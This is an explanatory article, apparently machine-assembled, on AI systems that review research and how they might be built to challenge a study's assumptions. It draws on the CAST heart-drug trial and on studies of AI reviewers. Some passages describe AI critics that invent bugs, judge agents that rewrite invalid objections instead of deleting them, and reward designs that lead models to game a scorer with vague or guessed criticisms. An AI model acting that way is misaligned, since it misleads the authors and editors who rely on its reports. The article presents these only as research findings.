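# AI review that challenges the assumptions of research

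## What is the difference between finding an error and questioning the framework?

In peer review, specialists read a colleague's paper before a journal or conference publishes it, or a proposal before a funder pays for it. The reviewers write down what they think is wrong or missing, and an editor or committee then accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back for changes. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, now do part of this reading. An AI reviewer is an LLM, alone or with tools such as search and code execution, that writes criticisms of a paper or proposal. Authors can also run one on their own drafts before anybody else sees them. This is a form of red-teaming, a term from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. In research, it means deliberately looking for ways one's own work could be wrong.

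Critics can challenge a study at five levels. In an invented example, a company gives 400 pupils a reading app for a term and reports that their reading test scores rose.

1. Calculation and reporting. The average in the main table does not match the scores in the appendix.
2. The step from results to claim. Scores rose only among the nine-year-olds, but the summary says that the app helps "children".
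3. The method. The company had no comparison group, so the pupils might have improved anyway.
4. The measure. The test times how fast pupils read words aloud, and the company calls the result comprehension.
5. The choice of question. The school wanted to know why a fifth of its pupils cannot read, and the company asked whether an app raises the average.

A careful reader can usually settle the first two from the paper alone, but the last two require outside knowledge of how children learn to read or what the school is for.

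An internal error is a fault by a study's own standards, such as a miscalculation or a conclusion its results do not support. A framework assumption is something a study needs to be true but does not test, and it could be false even if the researchers carried out every step correctly. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the objection would remain if the study were perfect by its own standards. A wrong average is an internal error because correcting the table removes the objection. Doubt about whether reading speed has much to do with understanding would remain however carefully the researchers timed the pupils, so it concerns a framework assumption.

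The test is harder to apply to objections about method, because some identify internal errors and others question the framework. The missing comparison group is an internal error because the company says that the app caused the improvement, and a causal claim requires a comparison. But suppose the company adds the group and runs the study properly for one term, and a critic replies that gains of this kind fade within a year. The study has no error, but the objection stands because the company has assumed that a term's gain lasts.

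In other cases, whether a flaw is an internal error or a framework assumption depends on what the field currently expects. Pupils in one classroom share a teacher, so their scores are not independent, and an analysis that ignores this will make its results look more certain than they are. Omitting a correction for this is an internal error if the field's textbooks require it. If nobody in the field makes the correction, the omission is a framework assumption, and a critic has to argue for the standard as well as apply it. If the critic persuades the field, reviewers eventually check for the correction routinely.

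Wording can also determine whether an objection identifies an error or questions the framework. If the company writes that its app improves comprehension, a reviewer can object that the results do not support the claim. If it writes only that the app raises reading speed, the paper no longer contains that error, but head teachers who buy the app to improve comprehension are still assuming that faster reading leads to better comprehension.

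The test separates the two kinds of objection but doesn't measure how useful they are. "Why study reading and not arithmetic?" would still apply to a flawless study, but it is a useless comment. So an objection of this kind counts as a framework challenge only if the reviewer also names a framework assumption, gives a reason to doubt it and says what would change if it were false.

### The heart-drug trial

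Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cited earlier studies in which survivors with more than ten of these beats an hour died at about four times the usual rate. There was also evidence that the beats were more than a by-product of a badly damaged heart. The entry for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* in CDEK, a database of drug trials, mentions epidemiological studies in which the beats independently added to the risk of sudden death. Several drugs could suppress the beats, and the obvious inference was that doing so would save lives.

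The pilot study in that entry began recruiting in 1983. Investigators randomly assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each for a year. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking what. A drug counted as effective in a patient if it cut the extra beats by at least 70 percent and runs of them by more than 90 percent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that flecainide met this standard in 83 percent of patients, compared with 37 percent for the placebo. Side effects were less common on flecainide and a second drug, encainide, than on the placebo.

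A perfect error-checker would have found little wrong with the pilot. The placebo figure shows that extra beats often subside without treatment, and the investigators had a comparison group to allow for that. With around a hundred patients in each group, they could conclude nothing about deaths, but the pilot was never meant to settle that question, as the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist James Maloney pointed out in a 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The checker would have correctly reported that the best of these drugs suppress extra beats, that patients tolerate them, and that the conclusions follow from the data.

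A framework challenge to the same study might have argued that the drugs help patients without symptoms only if reducing extra beats reduces deaths, which the pilot did not test. There was reason to doubt this, since several large, long-term trials of such drugs had already counted deaths and none had found a significant benefit. If it is false, the 83 percent has no bearing on whether anyone should take the drug, and doctors should hold off prescribing it to these patients until a placebo-controlled trial has counted deaths.

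The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets later set out the general logic. Extra beats were serving as a surrogate end point, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a 1996 article, stressed that correlation with the outcome is not enough to justify the substitution. The treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition. In simplified form:

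effect on deaths = (effect of the drug on extra beats × effect of extra beats on deaths) + effect of the drug by every other route

The pilot measured the first term in the brackets. The second could be close to zero if the beats are mainly a sign of damage. The last term could be large and harmful. Fleming and DeMets thought such unintended actions were the most important reason surrogates fail.

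The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, measured the whole sum. Its investigators first gave every eligible patient a drug openly and watched the heart recordings. They then randomised only those patients who tolerated the treatment and whose extra beats fell by 80 percent or more, as described in NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trial. So the surrogate was already "working" in everybody they tested. In April 1989 the safety board looked at the interim data and was surprised, Maloney reported, to find far more deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide than among those on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues gave the final count after an average of ten months:

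| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

That is a death rate of 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Moricizine, the third drug in the trial, later proved harmful too. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States had been taking these drugs.

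In the 1991 report, non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and new rhythm disturbances, were about equally common in the two groups. Closer checking might therefore not have been enough, since a reviewer who searched the side-effect tables of earlier studies for a warning could easily have found none.

Some researchers raised the objection in time, according to the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of the history. Leefmann (2021) retells it in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* and accepts it for the sake of argument. In Holman's account, Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference on what evidence the agency should require, researchers repeatedly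 asked to debate the suppression hypothesis, but the chair, who had industry support, prevented the debate. The FDA accepted suppression as the end point, although several of its own people said that it did not guarantee any benefit to patients. If Holman is right, the field knew of the objection and failed to act on it. An AI reviewer's task would then have been somewhat easier, because it would only have needed to apply a known doubt to a paper that left it out, not to have an original idea about the heart.

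Leefmann also notes that researchers published claims of therapeutic benefit based on suppression data. In those papers, inferring that suppressing these beats saves lives was a plain internal error, at the second level. The same claim was a framework assumption in the pilot study and the hypothesis under test in CAST, so nobody can label an assumption without saying which study it belongs to.

CAST itself led to new assumptions. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) said it was unknown whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors nevertheless applied this finding about heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

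### Why results alone seldom condemn a framework

The earlier trials had counted deaths and found no significant benefit, but that didn't rule out the idea that treating arrhythmia saves lives. CDEK's entry gives four possible explanations for the result: the wrong drugs, too few patients, the wrong patients, or "the lack of impact of arrhythmia treatment on mortality". Only the last would mean the framework was wrong. The other three are faults of method, and a cardiologist could reasonably respond to them by planning a better trial.

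The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament in the early twentieth century. Nobody can derive a prediction from a hypothesis H alone. The derivation also needs auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on, about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of accepted theory. If H and the auxiliaries together imply an observation that fails to appear, at least one of them must be false, but the failed prediction does not show which. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem wrote of the experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

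Duhem's best example is Newton's theory of light. Newton thought light was a stream of tiny projectiles, which, combined with his assumptions about the forces acting on them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists concluded that light was not made of projectiles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted Newton's assumptions only as a group, and that physicists who cared enough about the projectiles could have kept them and changed another assumption. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

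He meant this for physics. He thought comparing theory with fact was much simpler in physiology, so applying his argument to heart drugs stretches it, though he granted that a physiologist who reads a thermometer also relies on a whole group of theories. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and that people can keep any one of them, whatever the evidence, if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere. For Quine, the group tested together was the whole of science, and even the laws of logic were open to revision.

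The philosopher Larry Laudan has argued that the problem is less deep, because each version of the thesis, once separated from the others, turns out to be either true and harmless or dramatic and false. The heart trials give him some support by showing that researchers can reduce the number of assumptions in a bundle. The CAST investigators tested drugs known to suppress the beats in a large number of patients who had already responded, which removed most of the excuses that had protected the hypothesis. Someone could still hold that extra beats kill, and that these drugs do a separate and greater harm that hides the benefit of suppressing them. The count of 63 against 26 does not exclude this, and Echt and colleagues reported that they did not know the mechanism behind the deaths. But the trial did refute the practical claim that mattered to the patients, which was that giving them these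 drugs would save lives.

Logic permits researchers to protect a framework, and Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Imre Lakatos, a philosopher, explained why they usually do. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called most research "normal science". Its practitioners solve puzzles within a shared paradigm, a set of past achievements from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. When they fail to solve a puzzle, they tend to blame the attempt. They start arguing about fundamentals only when failures accumulate. Lakatos, writing in 1970, divided a research programme into a "hard core", which its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when results go wrong. He considered such adjustments legitimate. In his view, a programme is doing well as long as they lead to new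 predictions and some of those come true, and it is degenerating when they only accommodate unfavourable results. In these terms, wrong drugs and small samples were the protective belt of the suppression hypothesis.

### What constant challenge would cost

Kuhn thought science makes progress by leaving its framework alone most of the time. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) write in *Transformational Creativity in Science* that this lets researchers put their effort into the new contribution instead of justifying accepted concepts again. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to retooling a factory, an expense to reserve for when it is necessary.

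Schapiro and colleagues also model a field as a network in which each rule points to whatever it depends on, with no loops. The points that depend on nothing are the axioms. A point's "transformative potential" is the number of others that depend on it, directly or through a chain. They prove that the point with the highest score is always an axiom. Any rule that isn't an axiom depends on something deeper, and everything that depends on the rule also depends on that deeper point. The deeper point scores higher because the rule itself counts as one more dependent. A successful challenge to the deepest assumptions therefore changes the most, but it also requires people to rebuild the most. The score doesn't measure how likely an assumption is to be false.

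Error-checking is normal science in Kuhn's sense, with agreed criteria and a right answer. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed how people and AI agents work together in science. Their paper, *Puzzles to Paradigms*, puts peer review in a different category, the assessment of uncertain findings and contested claims. They warn that a system built for consistent, bounded tasks may falter when the evidence is in dispute. Current AI reviewers do tend towards procedural criticism.

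An AI reviewer that focused heavily on questioning the framework would not obviously be better. It could have asked the pilot investigators how they knew the portable recorders counted beats correctly, whether a year was long enough, whether patients in a trial resemble patients outside one, and why anyone should study drugs instead of diet. All these doubts pass the working test, and answering them all would have used up the study's time and money. The suppression assumption deserved attention because trials that counted deaths had already failed to support it, because the entire case for treating people without symptoms rested on it, and because a trial could find out whether it was true.

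## How is an AI system made to challenge assumptions?

Developers can try to get an LLM to challenge a research framework by writing more pointed instructions, dividing the work among several copies of the model, connecting it to a literature search, or training it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same methods at every stage of AI-assisted research, and many practical systems combine several. Only training changes the model itself. It is also the hardest method to apply here, because it requires scoring each objection, and there is no agreed way to score doubts about a framework.

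### Pointed instructions

The vaguest way to instruct an AI system is to ask it for a review. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4, then a leading model, with "Write feedback comments in the style of a scientific paper review". The model wrote about 20 comments per paper, and only 1.4 percent of them matched a comment by a given human reviewer of the same paper.

D'Arcy and colleagues' own system, MARG, used several agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. They told one agent, the "expert" on a paper's impact, to be skeptical: "Scrutinize the paper heavily, identifying any hidden assumptions". They gave the example of a paper whose algorithm for steering robots works only if the robots can move in any direction and accelerate instantly. Most real robots can't, so the paper needs to justify the assumption, perhaps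 by pointing to robots that turn in place and speed up quickly enough.

The example includes two parts of a framework challenge: the assumption and a reason to doubt it. It doesn't state the consequence if the assumption is false, which might be that the algorithm is useless outside a simulator.

The expert is the same model as the other agents, and it sees only a summary of the paper from a "leader" agent that coordinates the work. D'Arcy and colleagues separated the leader's job from the expert's because a leader with both sets of instructions often ignored the details. But in a third of the conversations they examined, the leader left out the summary. In one, it asked the expert about "potential shortcomings of the paper's assumptions" and attached only the placeholder "[insert summary here]". The expert usually pointed out the omission.

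The group of agents with this expert matched 8.9 percent of the comments in a human review, compared with 4.4 percent for a group focused on experiments and 3.3 percent for one focused on clarity. A second human reviewer matched 9.4 percent, with about half as many comments. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, not how many of the comments were framework challenges.

A more recent prompt goes after the assumptions of a whole field. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, built a system that turns a researcher's vague dissatisfaction into a research proposal. One of its prompts defines implicit assumptions as premises "that most people in the field never question", and gives clues for spotting them, such as sentences that begin "Of course we need" or "All methods rely on". The model then has to do three things:

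1. "List 3–5 implicit assumptions in existing methods".
2. "Pick the single most worth breaking".
3. Describe what the world looks like without it.

Yu and Qiu write the choice in the second step as a formula:

chosen assumption = the one with the highest (feasibility × novelty)

Feasibility measures whether the assumption has a workable way around it, and novelty measures whether dropping it opens up solutions that the literature has not explored. Neither measures how likely the assumption is to be false. Because the two scores are multiplied, an assumption that is almost certainly true but scores 0.9 on both (0.81) ranks above one that has strong evidence against it but scores 0.6 on both (0.36). That may be acceptable in a tool for generating ideas, where a researcher can try an idea and drop it, but a reviewer that used the same rule would favour bold objections over well-founded ones.

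Yu and Qiu tested the assumption-breaking step by removing it. Two LLMs scored the resulting proposals out of five, and without the step average novelty fell from 4.25 to 3.50 and impact from 4.40 to 3.72. The novelty result is partly circular, because the scoring instructions define novelty partly in terms of "broken assumptions". Feasibility also fell, from 3.09 to 2.72, and the wording of the instructions doesn't explain that. So the step probably improves proposals, but the test didn't examine whether the assumptions the system broke were doubtful.

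### Attack, defence and judgment

An LLM can produce objections far faster than anyone can check them, so many developers have some agents find weaknesses and others filter them. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) describes an elaborate version. An extractor copies the limitations that the authors admit. An analyzer has to "identify potential limitations that are not explicitly stated by the authors", which comes closest to a search for framework assumptions. A third agent looks for limitations a peer reviewer would raise, and a fourth compares the paper with related work. A judge scores their output and can send it back for another attempt, and a master agent merges everything into one list.

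The researchers compared the results with limitations taken from the papers and from public reviews. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, recall (the share of these known limitations that were found) rose from 49 percent with a single prompt to 58 percent with the first three agents and 65 percent with all four.

Adding agents or checks did not always help. With another small model, Llama 3 8B, three agents reached 66 percent recall but nine reached only 50. When the judge sent work back to the three agents, their recall fell from 66 to 54 percent, while precision, the share of criticisms that matched a known limitation, rose from 37 to 45 percent. Al Azher and colleagues think that the agents refined the points they already had instead of looking for new ones. Losing recall to gain precision is a bad exchange for anyone seeking framework challenges, which are likely to be among the less obvious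 points.

The final merging step could also lose framework assumptions. The master agent is told to "Prioritize limitations explicitly mentioned by the authors" and may add inferred ones only if they contribute something. Authors seldom list what they take for granted, so this gives framework assumptions a lower priority.

Other systems add a defender. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DIAGPaper, in which agents criticise a paper against set criteria, a rebuttal stage tests whether each criticism is valid, and a final stage ranks the valid ones by severity. In general, a challenger writes an objection, a defender looks for the best answer, and a judge decides whether to keep, narrow or delete the objection.

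MARG had an early form of this, in which a fresh group of agents checked each comment against the paper. In a sample of 30 checks, the agents failed to delete an invalid comment 47 percent of the time. In one case, the original comment was that the paper gave no details of an experiment. The agents found the details and agreed that the comment was invalid, but rewrote it as a complaint that the details were scattered across sections. MARG used GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models, but developers still need to decide whether the judge may turn a failed objection into a different one instead of deleting it.

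Framework challenges also need a different standard of defence. If a critic says that an average is wrong, a defender can settle the matter by finding the right figures in the paper. If a critic doubts an assumption that the study never tested, the defender can only reply that the assumption is standard in the field or that other studies support it. The judge therefore needs evidence from outside the paper. Without it, the judge will delete every framework challenge if it keeps only objections it can verify from the text, or keep them all, including the useless ones, if it keeps any objection the paper fails to answer.

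### Literature search

An AI reviewer can get this evidence by searching a database of papers before it writes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, with LLMs that searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and extracted relevant content from the papers it returned. They found that the search helped the models identify limitations and made their feedback more concrete. Their classification of limitations includes "unstated assumptions that may not hold", under methodology, but none of the eleven kinds of flaw they planted in papers for their controlled test is specifically an unstated assumption. Most are missing comparisons, unsuitable data, thin analysis or problems with citations. The test is therefore better evidence that search helps with ordinary criticism than with framework challenges.

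In Al Azher and colleagues' system, the agent that reads related work accounted for the rise from 58 to 65 percent with GPT-4o mini. Some of that gain may come from hindsight that a reviewer of a new submission would not have, because the agent reads later papers that cite the one under review as well as the papers in its reference list. With Llama 3 8B, adding the same agent lowered recall, apparently because the small model could not use so much extra text well.

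An AI reviewer should list a paper's assumptions first and then search for evidence on each one, because a search for similar papers can miss that evidence. Al Azher and colleagues' system keeps only passages that an LLM rates at least eight out of ten for relevance to the paper. For the heart-drug pilot, the most similar papers would be other studies of how well drugs suppress extra beats, which share the pilot's central assumption and provide little evidence about whether it is true. A query based on the assumption itself, such as "Do patients who take these drugs live longer?", is more likely to find the trials that counted deaths.

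### Training on planted flaws

Developers usually train AI reviewers in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model many inputs paired with the answers they want, and adjust it to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

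Both stages are easier with planted flaws, faults that somebody inserts on purpose into a sound text. Whoever inserts the flaw knows where it is and why it is wrong, so there is an answer key. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, had LLMs insert errors into 220 papers that leading AI conferences had selected for talks. The errors included contradictions in a method, overstated claims and missing ethical disclosures. Tu and colleagues first fine-tuned small models on sections of the corrupted papers, paired with descriptions of what was wrong and where. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

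reward = 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × conciseness − penalties

A larger LLM judged the model's findings by comparing them with the answer key and rating how concise they were. Blank answers lost 0.8 points, and answers in the wrong format lost 0.5.

| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% | 38.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 43.1% | 47.6% |
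| After reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 63.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, found 75 percent of the errors, but only 27 percent of its findings matched one of those errors. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other findings may have been real faults in the original papers. The judge that supplied the reward also graded the final test, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Still, the gains are large, and they came from training on errors that LLMs can produce cheaply in any quantity.

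OpenAI had already tried a related approach on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train a critic, CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves.

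CriticGPT also invented bugs. Across their models, McAleese and colleagues found that the critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT invent fewer problems, but on some tests it was less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each piece of code, added a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. Raising the bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more invented bugs. The researchers did not know which setting was best.

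McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without planted bugs, using only rankings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse. The researchers suspect that without a known bug to look for, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and that this made the reward model less reliable. Anyone training an AI to challenge a research framework would also lack known flaws to train on, since no contractor can plant them and write down the answers.

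### Training without an answer key

Developers could plant false assumptions in papers to train a system, but only ones already known to be false. Finding out whether a new paper's untested assumption is false may take years and a large trial, so most developers have instead based the training reward on human reviews, authors' replies or a judge model.

Wu and colleagues survey trained reviewers including REMOR, ReviewRL, RbtAct and GoodPoint. Later or more detailed accounts cover *REM-CTX* (2026), *ProReviewer* (2026) and *PaperCritic* (2026). Ryu, Cho and colleagues trained PaperCritic to judge whether evidence supports a paper's claims.

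| System | What its training favoured |
|---|---|
| REMOR (2025) | A combined score that includes criticism, relevance and practical suggestions |
| ReviewRL (2025) | Reviews that compare well with a human review, and similar overall ratings |
| RbtAct (2026) | Comments that authors can act on, judging from their replies to reviewers |
| GoodPoint (2026) | Comments that are valid and practical, judging from authors' responses |
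| *REM-CTX* | Reviews that make use of the paper's figures and outside research |
| *ProReviewer* | Completeness and suitable scores, then a judge model's rating of technical depth and grounding |
| Ryu and colleagues' PaperCritic | Well-founded, serious criticisms that also cover a reference list |

None of these rewards is specific to framework challenges, and some could discourage them. A model rewarded for writing reviews that resemble human ones gets little reward for raising a doubt that human reviewers overlook. Rewards based on authors' replies have a similar problem, because authors can easily act on a request for another experiment but may resist the suggestion that they measured the wrong thing.

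Judge models avoid the need for a human to review every paper, but their rewards can be inconsistent. *InternReviewner & InternAdvocate* (2026), which describes one agent trained to review papers and another trained to reply to reviews, warns that rewards often vary between judge models and prompts, which makes training unstable. The agents' developers switched to what they call objective rewards and included a check on the factual basis of the agents' arguments. Such a check could catch a critic that invents a trial, but it could not determine whether a real trial gives enough reason to doubt an assumption.

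Ryu and colleagues came closer to what framework challenges need, because they scored each criticism separately instead of the review as a whole. A criticism counts toward precision only if it is "sound", meaning its premises are correct according to the paper or knowledge in the field, and "substantive", meaning it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. The researchers labelled about 23,000 criticisms of 989 conference submissions with the help of an LLM, and the small model they built with these labels outperformed much larger ones on their test set.

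They left out how interesting a paper is because they considered this subjective, so most objections to the choice of question earn nothing. Relying on knowledge in the field is also awkward when the critic doubts the field's accepted knowledge. Even on ordinary criticism, the experts who checked the labels agreed only moderately. Two experts' verdicts on whether a criticism was high quality had an average correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Experts would probably agree less on framework challenges.

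### The price of a false alarm

Suppose that developers did find somebody, or some model, to decide which framework challenges are good. They would still have to set a price for false alarms, which are criticisms of things that are in fact sound. A simple reward is:

reward = good challenges − λ × false alarms

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each false alarm. If an objection has probability *p* of being good, writing it changes the expected reward by *p* − λ(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so a well-trained model will write only the objections above that threshold.

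A reviewer might have 20 possible objections to a paper. Two are promising, each with a 60 percent chance of being good. The other 18 are stock doubts, each with a 15 percent chance.

| Penalty λ | Chance needed to write an objection | Objections written | Good ones expected | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 20 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

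The model learns to object to everything when the penalty is small, because 16 false alarms lower its score by only 1.6 points. With the large penalty, it learns to raise no objections, even though two of them are more likely right than wrong.

Setting λ to a middle value does not fully solve the problem. A model may assign a 90 percent probability to an average being wrong, but it will seldom assign one that high to a whole field's assumption being wrong. If both kinds of criticism carry the same penalty, raising it eliminates challenges to the field's assumptions first. Developers could compensate by making important challenges worth more points, though someone would have to decide which challenges qualify. If a good challenge is worth *v* points instead of one, the probability threshold for writing it becomes λ/(*v* + λ). With λ at 1, raising *v* from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 50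 to 17 percent, so a doubt with a 30 percent chance of being right becomes worth writing.

In practice, *p* is the chance that the scorer will approve the objection, which may differ from the chance that the objection is good. If a judge model approves a vague doubt about generalisation 60 percent of the time, a model trained with λ at 1 will learn to raise that doubt about every paper, even if it is justified for only one in 20.

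Tu and colleagues penalize blank answers to discourage the model from staying silent. A blank answer could otherwise earn up to 0.4 points for conciseness alone, but the penalty lowers its best possible score to −0.4. A short but wrong finding can still earn 0.4, so guessing always scores higher than leaving the answer blank. This does little harm if every section contains an error, as in their training data, but it would encourage false alarms on sound sections.

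Ryu and colleagues avoided choosing λ by rewarding the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that makes no criticisms scores zero because it has no recall, and it loses precision if it objects to everything. But calculating recall requires a list of the criticisms worth finding, which Ryu and colleagues compiled from human and LLM reviews. A good challenge to a paper's framework that appears in neither set of reviews can improve precision but not recall.

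### The heart-drug pilot, step by step

A complete system without special training could handle the heart-drug pilot as follows. This illustration was written by hand with hindsight, not produced by a real system. The search covers only work published before the pilot's results.

1. **Separate the claim from its use.** The pilot claims that certain drugs suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors would use that result to decide whom to treat in the hope of preventing deaths.
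2. **List the assumptions.** The portable recorders count beats correctly. A year is long enough. Trial patients resemble other patients. Suppressing the beats reduces deaths. The drugs have no other fatal effects in these patients.
3. **Search for evidence on each.** The search finds no particular reason to distrust the recorders. On suppression and deaths, it finds the earlier trials that had counted deaths.
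4. **Challenge.** The challenger argues that the earlier trials cast doubt on the link between suppression and survival, and that the case for treating patients without symptoms depends on it.
5. **Defend.** The defender replies that the pilot never claimed to reduce deaths, and that faults of method could explain the earlier trials' results.
6. **Judge.** The judge accepts both replies. It deletes any suggestion that the pilot made an error or that the earlier trials refuted the suppression hypothesis. It keeps the challenge, because neither reply supplies evidence that suppression saves lives, and it drops the doubts about recorders and follow-up for lack of evidence.

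The final comment might read:

> *Illustration.* The high response rate justifies treating patients without symptoms only if suppressing extra beats also prevents deaths. Earlier trials of similar drugs found no significant survival benefit, although their designs may explain this. A placebo-controlled trial should therefore count deaths before doctors prescribe the drugs to these patients.

Several of the real designs could have missed or discarded this comment. Yu and Qiu's formula might not have selected the suppression assumption, because some cardiologists had already questioned it, making it less novel. The comment probably would not count as substantive under Ryu and colleagues' definition, since it doesn't undermine the pilot's main claim about suppressing beats. They also removed every criticism that contained an external citation from their training data, so a comment that cited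 the earlier trials would have been excluded.

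## What do AI reviewers criticise now?

AI reviewers mostly criticise how researchers carried out and documented a study. They also question a paper's concepts, assumptions and importance, but these points make up a smaller share of their criticism than of human reviewers'. The evidence comes from studies that split reviews into individual criticisms and sort or grade each one. Most of the AI reviewers in these studies had no step for finding assumptions, so the results show roughly what a model criticises without being asked to question a paper's framework.

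### How much of the criticism is conceptual

Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and AI reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They gave an LLM the full text of each paper and the conference's standard instructions. They then split all the reviews into separate points and sorted the weaknesses into four categories, adapted from a scheme for classifying what students learn:

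- Factual points concern missing or wrong information.
- Procedural points concern methods, experiments and implementation.
- Conceptual points concern theory, assumptions, interpretation or contribution.
- Metacognitive points concern the paper's view of itself, such as whether it admits its limits and how it describes its importance to the field.

In the invented reading-app study, a wrong average would be a factual weakness, and the missing comparison group would be a procedural one. Questioning whether reading speed measures comprehension would be a conceptual criticism, and saying that the company ignores the limits of a one-term study would be a metacognitive one.

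Yang and colleagues call the last two categories "high-order" critique. It made up 45.1 percent of the weaknesses raised in human reviews and 37.9 percent of those raised in the model's. The human share was higher for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

The model listed about 13 weaknesses per paper, compared with about seven in the average human review. Given those shares, that is roughly five high-order points per AI review and three per human one. But each paper had about four human reviews, so it still received more than twice as many high-order points from people as from the model.

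The researchers also scored how fully each reviewer argued a weakness, on a scale from 1 to 5. A bare claim scores 1, a claim with evidence scores 2, and a claim with a reason connecting it to the evidence scores 3. The top two scores require wider support for that reason or an answer to a counterargument. The model averaged 1.75 and the human reviewers averaged 1.58.

Yang and colleagues then tried an "expert" prompt on a sample of 600 papers. It told the model to pay more attention to the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution, alternative explanations and whether the evidence fits the claims. A developer who wanted more framework challenges might write a similar prompt.

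| Average over 600 papers | Human reviews | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order share of weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses both high-order and backed by a reason | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt greatly changed how the model argued but had little effect on what it criticised. It may have reduced the number of high-order points per paper from about five to about three, because the model listed only about eight weaknesses per paper with this prompt and 40.6 percent of them were high-order.

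In the third row, nearly every high-order point made with the expert prompt included a reason for doubt, which a framework challenge must have. This looks more encouraging, but the label requires only that a reason be present, so both the reason and the objection can be weak. Yang and colleagues interpret most of the change as a more formal style of argument. The model also asked fewer questions that would help authors revise the paper.

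Gemma3-27B, a free, downloadable model well behind the frontier, wrote the main set of AI reviews and did the labelling. When people checked 300 of the points, they agreed with Gemma on whether a weakness was high-order 78 percent of the time, but on whether it included a reason only 65 percent of the time. For a second model, Qwen3-32B, those figures were 86 and 89 percent. Most of the main differences between human and AI reviews kept the same direction when Qwen wrote the reviews, labelled them or did both. So the seven-point gap is probably real for models of this class, though a much stronger model might not have it.

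### Which topics they favour

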